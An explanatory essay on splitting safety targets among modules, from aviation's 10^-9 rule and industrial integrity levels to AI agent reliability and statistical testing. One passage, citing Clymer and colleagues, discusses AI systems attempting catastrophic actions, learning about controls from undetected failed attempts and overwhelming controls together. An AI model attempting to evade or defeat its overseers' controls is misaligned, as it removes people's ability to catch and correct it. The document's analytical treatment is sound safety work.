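This is the ε/n rule with n = 100. It let a manufacturer check each condition without waiting for the analysis of the rest of the aircraft. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values.

Accounts differ on the starting point. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a rate of roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is 4 × 10⁻⁷, and in Vincent's account regulators set the objective at 10⁻⁷ because they wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones. In the FAA's account, 10⁻⁷ matches the existing record. Figures from the UN's aviation agency, reproduced in Bond's doctoral thesis *Aircraft System Safety* (2006), put fatal accidents at 1.7 per million flying hours in 1975, between Vincent's rate and the FAA's. These rates are all of the same order,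 so the differences between them are lost in a derivation that rounds every step to a power of ten.

Less serious conditions have looser limits.

| Failure condition | Example of its effects | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
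| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, because data on component failures are rarely precise. If a hundred catastrophic conditions each had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, they would add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original budget.

Some conditions are dangerous only in one phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA applies the limit to these conditions per flight, because an hourly average would make the risk look smaller on longer flights. For example, a landing risk of 10⁻⁸ per flight would average 10⁻⁹ per hour over a ten-hour flight.

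Within each condition, manufacturers divide the target again among redundant modules. The FAA's example involves a *latent* failure, one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a dead backup. If the probability that the backup is already dead is 1/1000, the main module can be allowed to fail at up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, since the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the main module fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability of a dead backup must be at most 1/10,000. This probability depends on the interval between checks. A backup that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour has a 1/1000 probability of being dead after 100 hours without a check.

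The first division, among conditions, adds probabilities and is valid however the conditions depend on each other. The second multiplies probabilities, which requires independence. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense", so manufacturers have to study shared causes of failure separately.

The budget also leaves out important causes of accidents. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew and maintenance errors. For design errors in complex systems, it relies on *development assurance*, a process of setting, reviewing and verifying requirements, because nobody can test every state of such a system. The FAA also says that the probabilities are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

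### Are there a hundred conditions?

*AMJ25.1309 Change15*, European guidance on the same requirement, says that the number 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". A number was needed because otherwise nobody could tell whether a design met the total until all its systems had been analysed together. If the true number is N and every condition is at its limit, the total is N × 10⁻⁹. Ten conditions would use a tenth of the allowed total, while a thousand would bring the total to 10⁻⁶, as high as the accident rate from all causes that the British authority started with.

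No count for a modern airliner appears to be public, and engineers give different impressions of the number. Vincent repeats the figure of 100 but also writes that few aircraft-level conditions can be catastrophic. Koopman vaguely remembered an assumption of about ten, but suspected that modern aircraft have more equipment that can fail catastrophically. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the new guidance accompanies, notes that aircraft systems are far more integrated than they were in 1970. Integration makes counting harder because several conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination.

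The count also depends on how an analyst lists the conditions. "Loss or corruption of all cockpit displays" is one condition with an allowance of 10⁻⁹. If the analyst lists loss and corruption separately, the same displays have a total allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁹. Any scheme with a fixed target per item has this weakness unless someone also checks the sum.

Recent accident rates are consistent with the total budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025. At an assumed two hours per flight, that is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from all causes, so the worldwide average would be within the budget even if aircraft systems had caused every accident. The share caused by systems is smaller but may well exceed 10%. Bond found technical or maintenance factors in at least 11 of the 34 fatal accidents of 2005, though this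 category is broader than the system hazards in the British estimate.

A good safety record does not confirm the assumption of 100 conditions. The same record could result from 1,000 conditions, most of them far below their limits, or from 20 conditions, a few of them above their limits. The worldwide average can also be good even if one aircraft type has a poor record. The FAA credits the record to both fail-safe design and the numerical limits.

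Growth in fleets has weakened another part of the original reasoning. Replying to Koopman, Ladkin (2024) quoted *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. Lloyd and Tye considered 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, and calculated that a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one catastrophe in some 30 years, which they described as "close to the concept of 'virtually never'". Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115, and the same calculation for that fleet gives one catastrophe about every three years. Koopman thought 10⁻⁹ might be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no aircraft of a type ever suffers such a failure.

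These doubts would matter less if somebody regularly compared the assumptions with experience. Bond warned in 2006 that equipment in service can be less reliable than its designers expected. In 2021, Vincent wrote that there was still no systematic process for checking the assumptions behind safety assessments over an aircraft type's working life, although new aircraft could supply the data cheaply.

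### Integrity levels and the splitting of requirements

Other industries express targets as levels. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each covering a factor of ten. The levels have two scales, one for functions that respond to rare demands and one for functions that respond to frequent demands or run continuously.

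| Level | Failure probability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will accept a rupture once in 20,000 years. The shutdown function must then fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band.

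The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, so modules with "SIL 3" on their data sheets do not necessarily make a SIL 3 function. For example, a shutdown needs a sensor, a controller and a valve, all in series. If each fails on 0.0005 of demands, each is within the SIL 3 band, but together they may fail on up to 0.0015, which is only SIL 2. The designer has to divide the 0.0005 among the three modules, as before.

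A level also determines how rigorously engineers must specify, build and check the function. These measures address design faults, which failure rates calculated from worn-out parts do not account for. Under the standard, two redundant modules developed to the same level of rigour can together count as one level higher, provided that a design fault in one cannot by itself defeat the function and the two are sufficiently independent.

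ISO 26262, the standard for vehicle electronics, has a more elaborate version of this rule. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and calls the grades *automotive safety integrity levels* (ASILs). Below A is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. Under *ASIL decomposition*, designers may replace one requirement with two redundant ones of lower grades:

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
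|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

The pattern is easy to remember if QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, because each pair adds up to the original grade. Exponents also add when probabilities are multiplied, but the grades prescribe development methods, not probabilities. Nobody has shown that two modules built to grade B share as few design faults as the table implies.

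The standard permits the split only if the two modules are sufficiently independent, meaning that an analysis has found no plausible common cause or cascading failure that would violate the original requirement. Each module must also be able to satisfy that requirement alone. Running the same software on two processors generally does not qualify, because both copies contain the same faults. The designer may use less demanding development methods for each module, but the split does not relax the target for random hardware failures. The designer must still calculate the rate of these failures for the two modules together, which must stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour for a grade D requirement.

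The automotive and aviation standards also judge rarity over different populations. Koopman points out that ISO 26262 treats an event as improbable if it is unlikely to happen to a given vehicle, whereas aviation standards consider all aircraft of a type together. In a fleet of ten million cars, a fault that is improbable for each car can still occur somewhere every week.

### Numerical targets for AI systems

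Developers and regulators of self-driving cars have proposed numerical safety targets for complete systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and their Mobileye colleague Shaked Shammah estimated in a 2017 paper that human driving causes about one death per million hours. They argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, so they proposed a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving.

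The Mobileye figure is numerically the same as aviation's but much stricter, because it covers the whole car, while aviation's covers only one of an assumed 100 failure conditions. Dividing the Mobileye figure equally among 100 conditions would leave 10⁻¹¹ for each.

The European Commission's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles are more lenient. They suggest an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing one to market, based on European accident data, and allow manufacturers to justify other measures. If ten modules in series split this target equally, with no reserve, each would have a target of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

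The safety frameworks for general-purpose AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published up to 2025 rely mainly on *capability thresholds*, such as whether a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. These thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards, but they don't limit how often the safeguards may fail, so engineers have no system target to divide among the modules. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it doesn't specify a failure probability either.

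Copying aviation's derivation would be difficult for these systems. The British authority used years of accident records to estimate a tolerable rate and the share due to aircraft systems, and self-driving companies can start from human crash statistics. No comparable record exists for the worst outcomes that AI developers worry about, such as a model helping someone cause mass casualties, so the starting figure has to be a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The number of failure conditions is also harder to limit, because users of a general-purpose model keep finding new tasks for it, while an airliner has a fixed set of functions that engineers can check.

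## Extending the calculation to many steps, requests and copies

A system that must get through N uses without a failure is a series arrangement in time, because one failed use is enough to break the run. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the series formula gives

P(at least one failure in N uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A module that fails once in 1,000 uses gets through 100 uses without a failure 90% of the time and through 1,000 uses 37% of the time. It gets through 10,000 uses only about once in 22,000 attempts.

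The union bound also applies here, so the probability of at least one failure is at most Np, however the failures depend on each other. Np is also exactly the expected number of failures, because averages add even when events are related. The table gives the expected failures per year at three volumes that might suit a small firm's assistant, a bank's fraud check and a popular chatbot.

| Failure probability per request | 1,000 requests a day | 1 million a day | 1 billion a day |
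|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 365 | 365,000 | 365 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.365 | 365 | 365,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000365 | 0.365 | 365 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000000365 | 0.000365 | 0.365 |

The operator needs to know the expected number of failures if each one costs a refund, but the probability of at least one failure if a single failure would be irreversible. To keep that probability below 1% a year at a million requests a day, the union bound gives a target failure probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per request.

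### Stating the exposure

A target needs an exposure as well as a unit, meaning that it must specify how many uses it covers, over what period and across how many copies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to release, ties its target to a *deployment window*, the period for which an approval lasts. Its example of an acceptable threshold is a 0.1% probability of catastrophe during the window.

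The total risk a developer accepts depends heavily on the length of the window. If windows are independent, a developer who just meets a 0.1% threshold in each one accepts a total risk over a decade of about 1% with yearly windows and 11% with monthly windows. The threshold also applies to everything the developer deploys, taken together. If each of 1,000 independent copies were allowed a 0.1% risk, the probability of at least one catastrophe per window could reach 63%.

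### Uncertainty about the failure probability

The formula assumes that every use has the same known failure probability. Suppose instead that a module is equally likely to come from either of two production batches. Modules from the good batch never fail, and modules from the bad batch fail on 2% of uses. The average failure probability is 1%, but a long run without failures is much more likely than it would be for a module known to fail on 1% of uses.

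| Uses | No failures, if p is always 1% | No failures, if p is 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |

This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, which states that the average of a convex function (one whose graph curves upward) is at least the function's value at the average. Since (1 − p)^N is convex in p,

E[(1 − p)^N] ≥ (1 − E[p])^N

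where E denotes an average over the possible values of p. Uncertainty about p makes long survival more likely than the constant-p formula predicts, provided that the average stays the same.

Engineers often overlook that condition and put their best guess into the formula instead of the average. Suppose the best guess is a 0.01% chance of failure per use, but there is a 5% chance that a design flaw makes the true figure 10%. The best guess alone gives a 1% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses. Including the possible flaw raises that to about 6%.

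A mixture of good and bad modules can also look like a module that improves with use. After 100 uses without a failure, the probability that the module came from the good batch rises from 50% to 88%, and the chance that the next use fails falls from 1% to 0.23%, even though the module has not changed.

Statisticians call uncertainty *aleatory* if it comes from chance in the events themselves, and *epistemic* if it comes from missing knowledge about something fixed. Aleatory risks build up with repetition, and epistemic risks sometimes do too. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in its first month. If every month brings an independent 5% chance, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. But suppose instead that training made the system either permanently safe or, with probability 5%, so dangerous that it causes the disaster immediately. Then the risk over five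 years is still 5%, and running more copies of the system doesn't increase it.

However, whether the risk grows with use does not depend on whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. If a random event during training permanently determines whether the system is safe, the uncertainty is aleatory at that moment, but the risk does not grow with use. Conversely, a deterministic system might fail on a fixed 1% of possible questions. A user who cannot tell which questions these are and keeps asking unrelated ones faces a risk that grows with every question.

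The chance of at least one failure grows with use when each use carries a separate, independent risk, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Many systems combine this pattern with one in which a serious defect is either present from the start or not. If new software is going to fail badly, for instance, it often does so soon after installation. After that, it fails at a low rate because of hardware faults and unusual inputs.

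### Defects shared by many copies

When copies share their defects, failure-free operation is more likely, but so is the failure of many copies at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of a module each have a 1% chance of containing a serious defect. If the defects are independent, about ten copies will have one, and the operator can plan for ten repairs. If all the copies run the same software, there is a 99% chance that none has the defect and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of defective copies is ten in both cases, but an operator who can handle ten failures may be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

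The timing of failures matters because people respond to them. Clymer and colleagues considered the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n AI subsystems, such as an agent together with the program that monitors it, and called it naive. One of their reasons was that developers may notice a failed attempt at something catastrophic and tighten their controls before the next one. In their simplest case, developers withdraw every system as soon as they catch one attempt. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developers catch any, which for independent attempts has probability

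P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)]

For example, if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 49% chance of being caught, the probability of catastrophe is 2%, however many attempts would otherwise follow. The naive formula gives 63% for 100 attempts.

The lower figure depends on developers detecting failed attempts and having time to react. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI system may learn about the controls from an unnoticed failure and do better next time, so they suggest giving it practice attempts before measuring its success rate. They also discuss many systems misbehaving at once, which could overwhelm the controls before developers respond. A shared defect can cause this, and withdrawing the systems after the first caught attempt may then be too late.

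### The half-life of an AI agent

AI agents do long tasks in many steps, so their success rates can be used to test how failures build up. The research organisation METR gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or failure rate, per minute of human work. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The same decline would occur if tasks were long series of independent subtasks and the agent had to complete every subtask without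 being able to repair its mistakes.

Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 80% reliable on tasks of about 19 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts about three times. It also notes that the dataset was too small to measure horizons at success rates such as 95%.

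In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used the *Weibull* curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

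The change matters most at high reliability. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

The falling hazard may be the same illusion as the module's apparent improvement with use. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a time-horizon curve of either METR's form or the Weibull form, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a rising hazard within tasks.

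Zhao instead proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. If a task has a constant hazard, succeeding in two separate runs is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard falls during the task, succeeding in both runs is less likely, because the second half of the longer task is easier than a fresh start. If the hazard rises, succeeding in both runs is more likely. The comparison still works when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

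Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the leading models, two successes were typically about as hard as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, rather than twice as long, which points to a rising hazard. In the older release, the 95% intervals for all five leading models were entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard, even when Zhao used only runs started at different times. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely within that range when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

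Even the stronger result could have other explanations. Nobody observed the same task at several lengths, so the agents may find long tasks harder than the time humans take on them suggests. The hazard would also appear to rise if runs tended to succeed or fail together for some other reason, such as a shared server fault.

In METR's data, an agent's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the assumption that attempts are independent, with a success rate set by the task's length, "certainly wrong". Zhao reports that they found an agent's runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again, so a retry helps less than the product rule implies.

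The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of an AI's exposure to failure. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steeply. The effect of task length also depends on the type of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks and scored the share of each task that the models completed. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks under five minutes to 0.44 on tasks over two hours, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

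If the average error rate per step stays the same, errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs with no errors than independent errors would. The same is true of any series arrangement whose failures are positively dependent. Khanal and colleagues expected reliability to fall faster than independent errors would imply, partly because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". That reasoning is incomplete, because confusion lowers the chance of a perfect run only if it raises the average error rate or makes the agent's first mistake more likely.

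### Errors that cause more errors

Scoring every step of a run can show directly whether the error rate changes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, answered without written reasoning. It was almost perfect on the first step but fell below even odds within 15 steps.

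To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at step 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. This second effect was largely absent in models that reasoned in writing before answering, and the best of those tested, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one response.

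Other tasks show less sign of such a spiral. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that declining accuracy on several long computations, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, is consistent with small random errors building up.

In more open-ended work, an early mistake can persist until the end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures suggest that agents had chances to recover and rarely took them. They do not establish that the hazard is highest early on, because the study included only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure.

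### A million steps without an error

If errors persist, one remedy is to check each step before starting the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models had failed after at most a few hundred moves.

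Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The request contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, but left out earlier moves, which could contain mistakes. The system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), since these were more often wrong.

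The system completed all 1,048,575 steps correctly, although the model made an error on roughly one step in 1,000. Without voting, the chance of completing the whole task would have been about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. If the votes are independent, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error probability to about one in a billion per step, and the total failure probability to about 0.1%. A task 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four votes for the same total failure probability.

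One successful run is little evidence of how often the system would succeed again, and the calculation assumes that votes are independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This is reassuring but weak evidence of independence. If the model reliably got one in every 10,000 steps wrong, a test of this size would still have a 37% chance of including none of those steps, while the full task would contain about 100 of them.

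The full run showed some dependence between votes. When Meyerson and colleagues included overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected under independence. Discarding those answers reduced the number of such steps, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Voting can fail when a model is usually wrong on even a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a player swaps two equal rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them. The model o4-mini was almost always right on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces per side it was wrong more than half the time on a few, and extra votes on those steps make a wrong result more likely. Voting solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces per side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the puzzle with 13 takes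 only 195 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by giving the model slightly more context. If its answers for a step disagreed, they asked it to work out eight moves ahead, so that a wrong move could be recognized by its consequences, and then took a vote across these longer answers. This raised the success rate with 13 pieces per side from zero to 76%.

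## Testing whether each module meets its target

When a module's target failure probability is low, the evidence that it meets the target is usually a run of trials without a failure. The length of that run limits how low a failure probability it can support.

### The zero-failure bound

As with repeated use, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long clean run is unlikely unless the failure probability p is small. The tester chooses a confidence level γ, such as 95%, and rules out every value of p that would give a clean run a probability below 1 − γ. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − γ, so the upper bound on the failure probability is

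p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials at 95% | Clean trials at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

Testers have used the bound on real safety systems, including the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. They ran that software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 0.1% at 99% confidence, according to Bishop and Povyakalo's *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020).

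A 95% confidence level means that a module that fails on 1% of trials has at most a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. It does not mean that a module that passes has a 95% chance of meeting its target. If every module that a factory submits fails on 1% of trials, a few will still pass, even though none of them meets the target.

A good module can also fail the test. A module that fails on 0.5% of trials, half the limit, passes all 299 trials only 22% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% passes them all 74% of the time. A tester who expects an occasional failure can plan a test of 473 trials, which allows one failure and gives the same 1% bound. But the tester has to choose the plan in advance. A tester who aims for 299 clean trials and extends the test to 473 after a single failure will pass a module that fails on 1% of trials 7.6% of the time, rather than 5%.

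Repeated attempts weaken the evidence in the same way. Suppose a team repairs a module and restarts the test after each failure, but the repairs never change the module's failure rate of 1% per trial. The module still has an even chance of passing within about 14 attempts.

### What the trials must be like

The bound holds only under certain conditions, and Bishop and Povyakalo list the ones given in IEC 61508. One is that the trials have the same mix of demands as real use. Suppose a module completes 2,995 trials without a failure, but only 30 of them are hard cases, which make up 10% of real demands. Calculated from all 2,995 trials, the bound is 0.1%. But with only 30 trials on hard cases, the failure probability on those cases could be as high as 9.5%, which alone could make the module fail on 0.95% of real demands. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence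 bound for probability of failure per demand* examines what bound a tester can still claim when the two mixes differ.

The trials must also be independent. This is plausible for a reactor protection system, which restarts from the same state after each shutdown, but much less so for consecutive frames from a car's camera, which show nearly the same scene. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) therefore counts only one frame for every 1 to 10 metres of driving when estimating how much data a self-driving car would need. Likewise, a tester may learn little more about a chatbot from 299 rewordings of ten questions than from the ten questions alone. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for doubts about independence when calculating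 the bound.

Testers must also notice every failure. This is fairly easy for a reactor, because every simulated accident should end in a shutdown. For a program that screens messages, somebody has to know which messages were dangerous. If reviewers overlook half of the dangerous messages that the program misses, then the upper bound on its failure probability after a test with no recorded failures is twice as high as usual.

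Finally, a test result applies only to the version that was tested. Srivastava proposes that each result list the parts it depends on, such as the model, the prompts and the tools, and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical part would invalidate the result, while a small change to a peripheral part would not. Nobody has yet tested this scheme in practice.

### Combining tests of modules in series

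Suppose ten modules are in series and the tester wants to show, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on at most 1% of demands. One method divides both the 1% failure limit and the 5% chance of error by ten, so each module gets a limit of 0.1% and each test may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.5%. By the union bound, the chance that any of the ten tests is wrong is then at most 5%. Each module needs about 5,300 trials without a failure, or 53,000 in total.

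The other method asks how likely it is that all ten tests are clean. If the modules fail independently and each goes through n separate trials, this probability is

(1 − p₁)ⁿ × (1 − p₂)ⁿ × … × (1 − p₁₀)ⁿ = Rⁿ

where R is the probability that the whole system works. Keeping only the values with Rⁿ ≥ 0.05 gives R ≥ 0.99 when n is 299. The ten modules therefore need 2,990 trials in total, about one-eighteenth as many.

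Less testing is enough because the system can fail on 1% of demands only if the modules' failure probabilities add up to at least 1%. If they did, at least one of the ten tests would probably have shown a failure, even if each module had a good chance of passing its own test.

Bishop and Povyakalo show that this method works almost as well when the modules' failures aren't independent. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the probability that all ten modules get through n trials each without a failure is at most e^(−nS), where S is the sum of the modules' failure probabilities. By the union bound, S is at least the system's failure probability, however the failures depend on each other. So if the system fails on at least 1% of demands, the probability of seeing no failures is at most e^(−n/100). This is below 5% when n is 300, which is only one more trial per module than the method needs when the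 modules are independent. The tests must still be independent of each other.

If the modules have different numbers of trials, the bound depends on the module with the fewest. For example, if nine modules each complete 10,000 trials without a failure and a tenth completes 100, the system bound is 3%.

The 300 trials support a claim about the system but do not show that each module meets its target. They only put an upper bound of 1% on each module's failure probability, so a supplier who must show that one module meets a target of 0.1% still needs 2,995 trials of that module without a failure.

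A test of the complete system would need only 299 trials for the same 1% bound, and it would also cover residual failures, which tests of separate modules miss. Engineers test modules separately mainly because they can't test the complete system. Bishop and Povyakalo report that only one component's hardware was available for statistical testing at Sizewell B and at Hinkley Point C, another British nuclear plant.

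### Redundant modules without independence

For redundant layers, Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives a much weaker bound than multiplication does. If two layers fail together with probability Q, each fails with probability at least Q, so every clean trial of either layer is evidence that Q is small, and the trials of both layers can be added together. With 3,000 clean trials of each layer, the bound on joint failure is about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. Multiplying the two layers' separate bounds of 0.1% gives one in a million, which is 500 times lower only because it assumes the layers fail independently.

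Suppose a system takes a majority vote among three modules, and each module passes 1,000 trials. If all three run the same software, the tester has 3,000 clean trials of one program and a bound of 0.1% on the system's failure probability. If the three programs are different, the bound rises to 0.15%, because a fault shared by only two of them would outvote the third, and only 2,000 of the trials could have revealed it. Different programs may well fail together less often than identical ones, but clean tests of each program separately don't show this, so the smaller bound doesn't mean that identical software is safer.

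### The case for testing redundant modules separately

Testing a whole self-driving car would take an impractical amount of driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated that testing a car against their target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would take on the order of a billion hours, or thirty billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets the target, it would have to drive three times that far without a single death. They added that the testing would have to start again if one line of the planning software changed.

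Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the software that interprets a car's camera images. In their best case, a direct test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Mobileye's answer is to test redundant parts separately and multiply. In their 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put this in a result they call Corollary 1. It concerns T layers that must all fail for a module to fail, and m random examples. Let p̂ₜ be the share of the examples on which layer t fails, and let δ be the permitted probability that the bound is wrong. Then

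P(all layers fail) ≤ the product over all layers of cₜ × [p̂ₜ + √(2p̂ₜL/m) + 4L/m], where L = ln(T/δ)

The square brackets contain an upper bound on each layer's own failure probability, derived from Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed average can differ from the true average. The T inside the logarithm divides the permitted error among the layers, as in the first method for series modules. The constant cₜ is the allowance for dependence introduced earlier. It is the largest factor by which the failure of the previous layers can multiply layer t's failure probability.

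Suppose three layers each handle 100,000 examples without a failure. At 95% confidence, each layer's bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. With every c equal to 1.1, the bound on joint failure is about 6 × 10⁻¹². If the tester assumed nothing about dependence and used only the fact that the three never failed together on those 100,000 examples, the bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁵. The assumption about c lowers the bound by a factor of about five million.

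Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a plan for a car in 2017. Three sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology, vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The vote can miss a danger or report a "ghost", a danger that isn't there. If each subsystem misses dangers with probability p, and any two miss together with probability at most cp², the majority misses with probability at most 3cp², because there are three pairs. The same limit applies to ghosts, so the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6cp².

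They concluded that on the order of 10⁵ examples per subsystem would support a probability of 10⁻⁹. Each example apparently stands for an hour of driving. Their arithmetic is roughly right. With c = 1, p must be at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this for both kinds of error in all three subsystems, at 95% confidence overall, takes about 370,000 error-free examples.

### Mobileye's later position

By 2020 Mobileye was building two complete self-driving systems rather than three voting subsystems, as *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) explains. One drives with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light).

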